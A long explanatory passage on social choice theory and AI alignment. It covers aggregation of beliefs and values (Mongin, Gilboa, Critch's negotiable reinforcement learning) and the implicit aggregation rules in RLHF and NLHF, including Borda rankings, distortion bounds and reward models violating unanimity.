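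The lottery over favourites avoids this problem, because listing a policy twice doesn't change how many people favour it. It gives each person the same chance of deciding, which makes it the easiest of the four to justify to people who regard each other as equals. Nobody would gain by lying about their favourite if the lottery itself settled the matter, but when it is only a fallback, people can gain by naming a favourite that others dread.

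The 60 can gain even if nobody lies. Suppose one of them sincerely wants a model that incites violence against the 40, and the other 59 like it at least as much as a model that always helps. That model would be worth −30 to each of the 40. A 1% chance of it lowers their fallback from 0.4 to 0.1 and moves the Nash solution from (0.67, 0.5) to about (0.77, 0.35), which benefits the 60 even though none of them made a threat. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which favourites can enter the lottery, and anyone whose favourite they exclude will bargain from a weaker position.

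## When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem and the bargaining solutions rely on lotteries whose odds everyone accepts, such as the toss of a fair coin. But people who plan something together often disagree about how likely it is to work. Suppose A and B are considering a project whose results depend on whether some state s occurs. A gives s a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1:

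| | If s occurs | If it doesn't | Expected, by A's beliefs | Expected, by B's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility | +1 | −2 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| B's utility | −2 | +1 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A and B each expect to gain 0.7, so both approve. But if their utilities are on a common scale, the project lowers the total by 1 whatever happens. Each approves only because they expect the other to bear the loss.

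No single probability of s would lead both A and B to approve. If s has probability p, A's expected gain is 3p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. B's is 1 − 3p, which is positive only if p is below 1/3. At least one of them therefore seems to be mistaken, even if nobody can say which.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people share a preference but not their reasons for it. He argued that such agreement gives an outside observer no reason to adopt the preference. In his view, the observer has to know why people share a preference before adopting it. Everybody may want a bridge, for example, without having considered how it will redirect trade. His argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. A and B may both be able to defend their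 probabilities, and the problem arises only when we combine them.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a more dramatic example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain at least 0.1 by fighting. If they had similar beliefs about who will win, at least one of them would back down.

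Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it. They don't claim that anyone should stop the duel, and people may be entitled to take such risks. Society can let people act on a shared preference without ranking the result as better for the group.

Economists distinguish two versions of the Pareto principle. The ex ante version requires the group to follow unanimous preferences between prospects, which specify an outcome for every state, before anyone knows which state will occur. The ex post version requires it to follow unanimous preferences between outcomes once the state is known. Ex ante Pareto favours A and B's project, but ex post Pareto doesn't rank it because one of them gains and the other loses in either state.

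### Why ex ante Pareto conflicts with expected utility

Leonard Savage's decision theory (1954) covers choices without agreed odds. If someone's preferences over prospects satisfy his axioms, those preferences determine a probability for each state and, once we choose a zero and a unit for the utility scale, a utility for each outcome. We can then ask whether a group can satisfy the same axioms as its members.

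Mongin proved in 1995 that a group usually can't satisfy both Savage's axioms and ex ante Pareto when its members differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. In their two-person version, Mongin and Pivato assume that the preferences of A, B and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, that the group respects ex ante Pareto, and that A and B rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. Under these assumptions, if A and B have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities.

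The proof starts, like Harsanyi's, by showing that the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. With equal weights, A and B's sum is

0.9u_A(s) + 0.1u_A(t) + 0.1u_B(s) + 0.9u_B(t),

where t is the state in which s doesn't occur. A's utility in s counts nine times as much as B's, and in t it counts one ninth as much. But a group that obeys Savage's axioms has one utility function for outcomes, which it multiplies by the probability of each state, so A's weight relative to B's must be the same in both states. Choosing different weights at the outset doesn't help, since this multiplies 9 and 1/9 by the same number and they remain unequal.

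The impossibility result has only degenerate exceptions. If A and B have the same probabilities, the group can use Harsanyi's weighted sum of their utilities. If they have the same utilities, it can use a weighted average of their probabilities. Otherwise, one of them must have a weight of zero. With three or more people, there are some further exceptions.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) had reached a similar conclusion from different premises. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. They proved that the group must then take its beliefs from a single person.

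Even if the group adopts A's beliefs and adds up the two utilities, it still expects a loss of 1 from the project that A and B both want. It would approve the project only if it gave A's utility more than about 2.4 times the weight of B's. To respect unanimity about every possible project, it would have to ignore B's values completely.

Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility holds even under a weaker theory of group rationality, in which the group satisfies little more than statewise dominance. Statewise dominance requires the group to prefer one prospect to another if it prefers the first one's outcome in every state. Our project shows why the impossibility remains. A group that adds up utilities with equal weights finds the project worse in both states, so dominance requires it to reject the project, while ex ante Pareto requires it to accept.

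The group could instead let its values depend on the state, caring nine times as much about A if s occurs and nine times as much about B if it doesn't. This is sometimes reasonable. Mongin and Pivato give the example of an observer who cares about the distribution of income but would stop caring if the greenhouse effect had nearly destroyed life on earth. But the group's preferences then no longer determine its beliefs. Doubling the importance of everything that happens in s has the same effect on the group's choices as doubling the odds of s, so we can't tell from its choices which it has done.

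### Counting only agreement on shared odds

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by restricting the Pareto principle to prospects for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such prospects, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to one. Further conditions ensure that none of the weights is negative.

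Surprisingly, a condition about shared odds also determines what society believes when people disagree. The key step in the proof uses an event that everyone thinks has a probability of 1/2. Everyone is then indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent as well, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2. The rest of the proof extends this to other events, assuming that people can divide events as finely as they like.

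If the group weights A and B equally, it gives s a probability of 0.5 and values the project at −1. It can reject the project without breaking the restricted principle, because A and B disagree about how likely s is.

But people can agree about the odds by coincidence. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, A and B want the same thing and start with the same beliefs about three states. A then learns privately that state 3 is false, and B learns privately that state 1 is false. They have to choose between prospects g and h:

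| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| A's new probability | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B's new probability | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Utility of g to both | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Utility of h to both | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Both think g has a 96% chance of yielding 100, so the restricted principle requires society to prefer g. Yet their combined information implies that the true state is state 2, where h is better. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection and adds that people's beliefs already reveal their private information. In our table, the zeros show what each person has ruled out. A planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle can therefore combine their information instead.

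When a group averages its members' probabilities, the result also depends on whether it averages before or after learning from new evidence. Suppose A gives s a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.1, and they see evidence that is twice as likely if s is true as if it is false. If the group averages first, it gets 0.5, which Bayes' rule updates to 0.67. If A and B update separately first, they reach about 0.95 and 0.18, which average 0.56.

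Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that groups can avoid this inconsistency by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically, and that no other continuous, minimally Paretian rules avoid it. For two people with equal influence, combining beliefs geometrically means multiplying their probabilities for each state, taking the square root and rescaling the results to sum to one. A and B's group then reaches 0.67 in either order. In the private-information example, the same calculation gives state 2 a probability of 1, because each of the other states gets a probability of zero from at least one person.

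Another restriction is based on tastes instead of odds. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a principle from Danan and colleagues under which society follows unanimity if people don't disagree in their tastes over the relevant outcomes. Society must still add up utilities, but it may hold a set of probabilities, provided each is a weighted average of its members' beliefs. For A and B, that allows any probability of s from 0.1 to 0.9. The private-information example is a problem for this principle too, because A and B have the same tastes and both prefer g.

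### Requiring a belief that everyone could share

Gilboa and Schmeidler, with Larry Samuelson, later proposed a more permissive test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013). A change counts as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it and some single belief would lead all of them to prefer it. They don't have to hold that belief, or even agree on the odds.

One of their examples is a bet on the price of oil. Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Both want to bet their dollar, but under any shared belief at most one of them would expect to profit. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks the chance of success is 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks it is only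 30% but is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit. Barry breaks even at a probability of 1/6, and Agnes can only gain, so they would both still want the deal if they agreed on any higher probability.

| Case | Shared beliefs under which both would agree |
|---|---|
| A and B's project | None |
| The duel | None |
| The bet on oil | None |
| Agnes's company | A chance of success above 1/6 |

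A suitable shared belief exists exactly when every weighted average of the affected people's utilities is higher in at least one state after the change. A and B's project fails this test because their equally weighted average is lower in both states. The test covers every set of weights, so it does not require comparing utilities between people. It also does not require knowing what people believe, only that they all want the change, which would help a regulator who can observe a fund's trades but not its expectations.

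The test sometimes gives a different answer from Mongin's. Mongin and Pivato illustrate spurious unanimity with a prospect that yields 20 to A and −10 to B in one state, and the reverse in the other. Doing nothing yields 0 to both. Each gives a probability of 0.6 to the state that favours them, so each expects 8. Their reasons conflict, but each would still expect 2 under the other's beliefs, and the total rises by 10 in both states. It seems wrong to disregard their agreement, since each would still choose the prospect after adopting the other's beliefs.

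The supporting belief may be one that nobody finds plausible. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong would require it to be a weighted average of people's actual beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reply that if each person can be wrong, they can all be wrong, and that a departure from the usual Pareto principle should be small. No test of this kind replaces sharing what people know. In the private-information example, switching from h to g passes their test because the beliefs A and B started with support it.

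### Judging only the outcomes

A group could also ignore people's preferences between prospects. It would form its own probabilities, evaluate everyone's utilities in each state and choose on that basis. The argument for this is that evidence can show people's probabilities to be wrong, even if their values are their own to decide. A planner who thinks the duellists are overconfident doesn't have to defer to their confidence as she might to their tastes.

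Somebody then has to supply the probabilities. Their choice doesn't matter for A and B's project, because its total is −1 in both states. But most decisions are less clear, and whoever supplies the probabilities will have a lot of influence over them.

Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse raised a deeper objection, which Mongin and Pivato discuss. An outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, the outcome of a sale may be that B owns the shares, but their value to B depends on what the company does next year. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which an observer keeps switching between two options as they refine the description. A group can fix the level of detail in advance, but that choice may then determine what the group does.

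### A machine with two principals

Computer scientists have asked what happens if we keep ex ante Pareto and give up the group's fixed values instead. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who build one machine to act for both of them, such as a couple with a domestic robot or two nations with a powerful AI system. The machine alternates between observing its surroundings and acting. Before it starts, the parties choose a policy, which specifies what it will do after every possible series of observations. They have different values and different beliefs about the world, and each knows what the other believes.

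A policy is Pareto optimal here if no other policy is better for both parties, each judging by their own beliefs. Since the machine can choose between policies at random, the feasible set is convex, so every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Critch shows that after any series of observations, the machine must then choose the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

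Here w_A is A's starting weight, P_A is the probability that A's beliefs assigned to those observations given the machine's actions, and E_A is A's expected utility from now on, according to A's beliefs. B's terms are defined the same way.

The formula follows from splitting each party's expected utility into parts, one for each series of observations the machine might receive. Each part is the probability of that series multiplied by the expected utility given that series. The machine will receive only one series and can plan for each separately, so the best policy maximises every part of the weighted sum.

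The machine must therefore give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predicted its observations. Suppose A and B start with equal weights. If the machine observes s, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. If both think such observations are independent and the machine observes s again, A's weight rises to about 0.99. If the second observation is not s, the weights return to 0.5 each. When the parties have the same beliefs, P_A equals P_B, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

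The same ratios of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 prevented the group from having a single utility function in Mongin's theorem. Critch's machine accepts them. It acts as if a hidden coin had determined whether A or B is right about both the facts and the values. Critch calls the coin a fiction and notes that many people would consider it a mistake to mix facts and values this way.

His own example concerns a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy, even though they both prefer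 it. It always splits the cake if neither weight is more than twice the other, and otherwise it gives the whole cake to the person with the larger weight, whatever the colour.

### The frozen-lake experiment

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell programmed a simple machine of this kind. It moved around a grid representing a frozen lake with two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would go as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping to an unintended neighbouring square. The machine could always detect its position, but it was not told which principal was right about the ice. The researchers computed its policy in advance, then ran it in worlds that matched each principal's beliefs.

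When moves never slipped, the machine first headed for goal 2. Each successful move shifted weight to principal 1, and by the ninth frame, after eight successes, the machine turned towards goal 1. Principal 2 had assigned eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. When moves could slip, the first one did. Principal 1 had thought a slip impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the machine went to goal 2.

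The researchers worried that a losing principal might want to end the cooperation. To measure the reward that principal would expect, they simulated 100 continuations from each position along the two paths, assuming the principal's beliefs about the world were correct. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the machine turned at the ninth frame, then fell sharply. Principal 1's expected reward collapsed after the first slip.

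The experiment shows that the program behaves as the theorem requires, but both principals were simulated, so it can't show whether people would accept the arrangement. In the NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one reviewer wanted tests in which the machine could observe only part of its surroundings, which the theory allows. Another doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair agreement to an efficient one that favours the other side.

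### Can the loser complain?

Critch and his colleagues describe the shifting weights as a way of settling bets. If the cake looks red, Bob gets nothing and will probably wish he had agreed to split it. But he accepted the policy in advance, knowing that he might lose, because he expected 27 from it instead of 20. Critch adds that if the parties refuse such terms, they forgo a Pareto improvement.

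This is a good answer to Bob if he has merely been unlucky. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has no complaint against the insurer. But insurance can be worthwhile for both sides even if they agree about the risk of fire, and the bet on the cake can't be worthwhile for both if they agree about the chance of red. If that chance is p, Alice expects 30p and Bob expects 30(1 − p), a total of 30, compared with 40 from splitting the cake. No shared belief would therefore make both prefer the bet, so it fails the no-betting test. The theorem shows what ex ante Pareto requires, but anyone who rejects spurious unanimity already has a reason not to require ex ante Pareto. A designer who averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs and kept their weights equal would have the robot split the cake.

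The bet also differs from an ordinary wager because the stake is influence over everything the machine does later. A nation whose experts were wrong about a few early observations could lose nearly all its say in a shared system, even on questions unrelated to those observations, just as the colour of the cake has no bearing on who should eat it. If governments made the agreement, many of the people who bear the loss never agreed to the bet.

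Consent is also less convincing if the parties haven't shared what they know. Critch assumes that each knows the other's beliefs and has already decided not to revise their own. He acknowledges this is unrealistic if one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't. Bob would then want Alice's evidence before betting against her, and might give up some of his weight to get it. Bob might also do better with no agreement, since Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee each party at least what they would get without one.

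The machine also needs the parties' real beliefs. In the cake example, Alice can gain by lying about hers, although one of the NIPS reviewers suggested that rewarding good predictions would remove the incentive to lie about them. Suppose the starting weights are equal and fixed, Bob reports his beliefs honestly, and Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake looks red, her weight is still five times Bob's, so she gets all of it. If it looks green, Bob's weight is only 1.8 times hers, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get by splitting the cake.

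## How training on human feedback already aggregates disagreement

Critch's machine acts on weights that its principals agree on before it starts. In the usual way of training language models on people's judgements, nobody chooses weights. The training still turns conflicting judgements into one ranking of answers, so it applies an aggregation rule, whether or not its designers intended one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that has worked out which rule it is.

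### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps. First, people see a prompt with two possible answers and say which they prefer. Second, developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the gap between the two scores:

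P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of 0 between two answers' scores gives each an even chance of being picked, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The developers pick the scores that make the observed choices as likely as possible. Each answer gets one score for everybody, so if 70% of people prefer y and 30% prefer z, the fitted scores are the same as for one person who picks y 70% of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user". Combining people this way does little harm when they mostly agree and their differences are mistakes, but it is harder to defend when they disagree about values.

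Third, the developers train the language model to maximize the average score of its answers minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the language model could adopt any distribution over answers, the best one would multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(k × score) and rescale the results to add up to one, where k is larger when the penalty is weaker.

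### Why the reward ranks answers by Borda score

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This is another form of the Borda count, which gives an option points from each voter based on how many other options it beats. Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, both answers in each pair drawn independently from the same pool, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

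Suppose we raise the score of one answer, y, slightly. The fit improves if y's actual win rate against random opponents is higher than the model predicts, and gets worse if it is lower. At the best fit no small change can help, so the two rates must be equal:

Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over random opponents z.

The right-hand side is the same function for every answer, and it rises with r(y). Ranking answers by Borda score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found this equality in 1929 while working out how to rate tournament players.

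For example, suppose 65% of people rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst and the other 35% rank them b, c, a. If every pair comes up equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Prefer it to a | Prefer it to b | Prefer it to c | Average | Fitted reward | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | | 65% | 65% | 65% | 1.51 | 2 |
| b | 35% | | 100% | 67.5% | 1.59 | 1 |
| c | 35% | 0% | | 17.5% | 0 | 0 |

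The reward ranks b first, although 65% of people like a best. The fitted model predicts that b beats a 52% of the time, when the true figure is 35%, and that b beats c 83% of the time, when it is really 100%. These errors cancel out because the fit only has to match each option's average win rate.

Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability. Nobody ranks b last, while 35% of people rank a last. Critics of the Borda count complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This sense of "acceptable" is also narrow, because the score records only how often people choose an answer over its rivals, not how strongly the others object.

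The last step of training can turn a small lead into a large one. If people's preferences stay the same and the reference model produces a, b and c equally often, the trained model gives b 47% of the time and a 43% when k is 1. When k is 10, the figures are about 68% and 32%, and when k is 50, it gives b about 98% of the time.

Many developers treat the minority's labels as noise and take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward. Training then approximates a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, so a comes first. A majority of 51% now counts as much as a unanimous one. Whether a or b is the better choice is debatable, but the majority vote decides between them, even though it looks like data cleaning.

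### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores depend on which alternatives people see, and language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose we add a reworded copy of answer a to the three answers, and people are evenly split between the two wordings. Answer a now has an average win rate of 60% (50% against its copy and 65% against each of the other two). The average for answer b falls to about 57%, because two of its three comparisons are now with versions of answer a. Answer a therefore overtakes answer b even though nobody's preferences have changed.

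Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers that resemble many other possible answers. The two wordings of answer a would then share the weight that a had alone. The guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as an answer changes, and the designer still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

### Comparisons don't reveal how much people care

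With only two answers, an answer's Borda score is the share of choices it wins. Suppose 60% of users would gain 0.3 from getting y instead of z, and 40% would lose 0.6. If these numbers are on a common scale, switching to y changes average utility by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.06, so a utilitarian would choose z.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has their own Bradley-Terry model and picks y over z with probability σ(β × (utility of y − utility of z)). They call β the temperature, although choices become more reliable as it rises. If β is 10, the 60% pick y with probability σ(3), about 95%, and the 40% pick it with probability σ(−6), about 0.2%. So y wins about 57% of comparisons, and training gives it the higher reward.

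The trouble is that σ flattens out. Someone who would lose 0.6 can't be much more certain to reject y than someone who would lose 0.3, because both will nearly always reject it. Oddly, less reliable choices carry more information about intensity:

| β | Share of comparisons y wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 57% |
| Very large | 60% |

When β is 1, each user chooses almost at random, and the probability of picking the option they prefer exceeds 50% by an amount roughly proportional to how much they have at stake. The minority's larger losses therefore count for more, and z wins. When β is very large, each person always picks what they prefer, so the comparison is a majority vote.

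More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If every user gained about 0.03 from y, y would also win about 57% of comparisons at a β of 10, so the developers would see the same results whether the population gained 0.03 on average or lost 0.06. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in utility. Methods that track several choices by the same person can sometimes tell the populations apart.

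### Nash learning from human feedback

Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), treats training as a game between two players instead of fitting a single reward. Each player chooses a policy, which is a probability distribution over answers. We draw one answer from each policy and ask a randomly chosen person which is better. A player's payoff is the probability that their answer wins minus the probability that it loses. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies at which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

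If the policies are unrestricted, the equilibrium is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. It picks a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat on average. When a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, that answer gets all the probability, so in the table above the rule always picks a. When majorities form a cycle, as they do for the three plans for sharing 12 hours of computer time, the rule must choose at random, and it picks each plan with probability one third. No single reward could represent that cycle, because scores always put options in an order. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cyclic preferences in human data.

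Despite its name, NLHF differs from the Nash bargaining solution. It uses only the rates at which answers beat each other, with no fallback or product of gains. Suppose 51% of people value y at 1 and z at 0, and the other 49% value them the other way round. NLHF always gives y, and the 49% get nothing. If each group sent one negotiator and both had a fallback of 0, the Nash bargaining solution would be a fair coin toss between y and z.

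NLHF also doesn't recover the preference intensities that comparisons leave out. In the example with gains of 0.3 and losses of 0.6, y wins most comparisons when β is 10, so NLHF picks y, as RLHF does.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the highest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is ever lost. In the last example, suppose the 60% value y at 0.3 and z at 0, while the 40% value y at 0 and z at 0.6. The average utility is 0.18 for y and 0.24 for z, so a method that chooses y has a ratio of 1.33 for this population and a distortion of at least 1.33.

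Their main results are as follows, with the approximations in terms of β holding when β is large:

| Method | Free to choose any policy | Must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, if each user makes one comparison | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

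NLHF's distortion is exactly (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, which assumes that a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. At that value, NLHF's distortion is about 2.34, so it always delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average. In their model, direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF.

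The limit in the last row comes from populations in which comparisons give no information about which answer is best. Let β be 10, and suppose 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group nearly always chooses the special answer, and the large group slightly favours the alternatives, so every answer wins half of its comparisons. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.048, five times the average for any other. With only one comparison per user, a method can't identify the special answer, and if there are many answers, it will almost certainly choose a different one.

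NLHF meets this limit because of what an equilibrium guarantees. If a user values one answer at u and another at v, both between 0 and 1, and β is 10, the user's chance of choosing the first can't exceed one half by more than 2.5u − 0.5v. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging over users therefore gives

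0 ≤ 2.5 × (NLHF's average utility) − 0.5 × (the best average utility),

so NLHF delivers at least a fifth of the best average. The same argument works if both players must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference model, as long as we compare NLHF with the best policy that obeys the same limit. For RLHF without that limit, we know only that its favourite answer does better against random opponents than the best answer does. The proof then has to use the inequality twice, which is why the upper bound is squared.

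RLHF can do much worse when it must stay near the reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers, K, L and M. Let β be 10, and suppose one user in 5,000 values L at 1 and both K and M at 0. Everyone else values M at 1, K at 0.1 and L at 0. The reference model splits nearly all its probability between K and L. It produces M so rarely that the permitted training can barely raise M's probability, so the choice is effectively between K and L. Users would pick K over L in 73% of comparisons, and K's average utility is about 500 times L's.

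But if nearly all the comparisons involve M, the scores of K and L depend on how each does against M. K wins about 2.2 of every 10,000 such comparisons, and L wins about 2.5 because a few users love it. L therefore gets the higher reward, and RLHF moves the model towards L.

This case is extreme because M has to appear in the comparison pool about 21,000 times as often as K or L, while the model itself almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues don't settle how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference model's own distribution. They know only that distortion can still be as high as about β. The entry "without any limit" also assumes that developers don't draw the two answers in a pair independently. This happens, for example, on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between language models and shows new and highly ranked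 models more often than others.

All the bounds are worst cases over populations, not estimates of what existing models lose. For the positive result on NLHF, Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and assume that training can reach any permitted policy and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. The last assumption is an implicit interpersonal comparison, since a careless rater with strong preferences gives the same answers as a careful rater with weak ones. If carelessness varies, "average utility" in these theorems gives careful raters more weight.

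The average can also be good while one group gets nothing, as with the 49% above. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that NLHF's guarantee holds for the population as a whole but doesn't extend to subgroups, and they propose a way to match that guarantee for each of several known groups.

### How a reward can reverse a unanimous preference

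The Borda count respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then y beats any third answer at least as often as z does, and it also beats z. But this guarantee depends on being able to set each answer's score independently of the others. Real reward models compute scores from features that many answers share, which lets them score answers nobody has rated.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and training only chooses the weights. We can build a small example with two features, length in hundreds of words and a score for clarity. Three quarters of people add the length to twice the clarity and prefer the higher total. The others just want the shortest answer. If every pair comes up equally often and people always choose what they prefer, the best Bradley-Terry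 fit gives:

| Answer | Length | Clarity | Rank for the 75% | Rank for the 25% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 11 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1.56 |
| q | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.04 |
| r | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.170 |
| s | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.173 |

Everyone prefers r to s, because r is shorter and clearer, and the people who like length care even more about clarity. The fitted reward still ranks s above r. It adds 0.105 per hundred words and 0.068 per point of clarity, so r loses more from being ten words shorter than it gains from being clearer.

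The other pairs cause this. Answers p and q differ only in length, and most people prefer p, so length needs a substantial weight. Clarity would need an even larger weight to put r above s. But r and s are so alike that their scores are nearly equal under any reasonable weights, so ordering them correctly barely improves the overall fit. The features don't cause the problem, because the first group's own weights would have put r above s, as everyone prefers.

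Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with any training objective whose measure of error is convex and never falls as a mistake gets larger, including the Bradley-Terry objective. (A later paper notes an incorrect value in their proof, but correcting it doesn't change the result.) Ge and colleagues also showed that taking majority votes first doesn't solve the problem, because no rule that uses only which option each majority prefers and outputs a weighted sum of features can always respect unanimity.

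Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that does. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and it chooses the one with the most majority wins. In the example it gives p, q, r, s, which is the ranking of the 75%. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Their rule assumes that each person's ranking comes from some set of weights on the same features.

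More flexible rewards don't remove the failure, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended it to polynomials of any fixed degree, and to small neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters have suitable limits. Their construction needs more answers as the reward becomes more flexible, such as 112 for polynomials of degree 10. They compare training to spending a budget, because large score gaps add to the loss when people disagree, and training puts those gaps on the comparisons that matter most to the overall fit. If developers could arrange for comparisons to cover all directions in feature space evenly and with equal differences, linear rewards would respect unanimity again under suitable assumptions, though they could still go against majorities.

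In all these constructions, the misranked answers are nearly identical, like r and s. The theorems therefore show that unanimity isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that violations are common or serious. With thousands of raters, all of them rarely agree on a pair of answers. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward that combines these principles could score an answer above one that is better by every principle.

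In our example, adding only 0.004 to r's score would put it above s. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, turned this kind of correction into a method. They add a separate adjustment to each answer's weighted sum, and find the smallest total adjustment that makes the reward follow all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. Where majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but keeps every unanimous preference. It always works on the answers in the data, whatever the raters' preferences or the features.

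However, adjustments exist only for answers that people have already rated, and a deployed reward has to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore use a second version that also penalises mistakes in the weighted sum itself, and they deploy only that sum. It no longer comes with a guarantee, but on one real dataset it had about 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward.

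## Training methods that choose an aggregation rule openly

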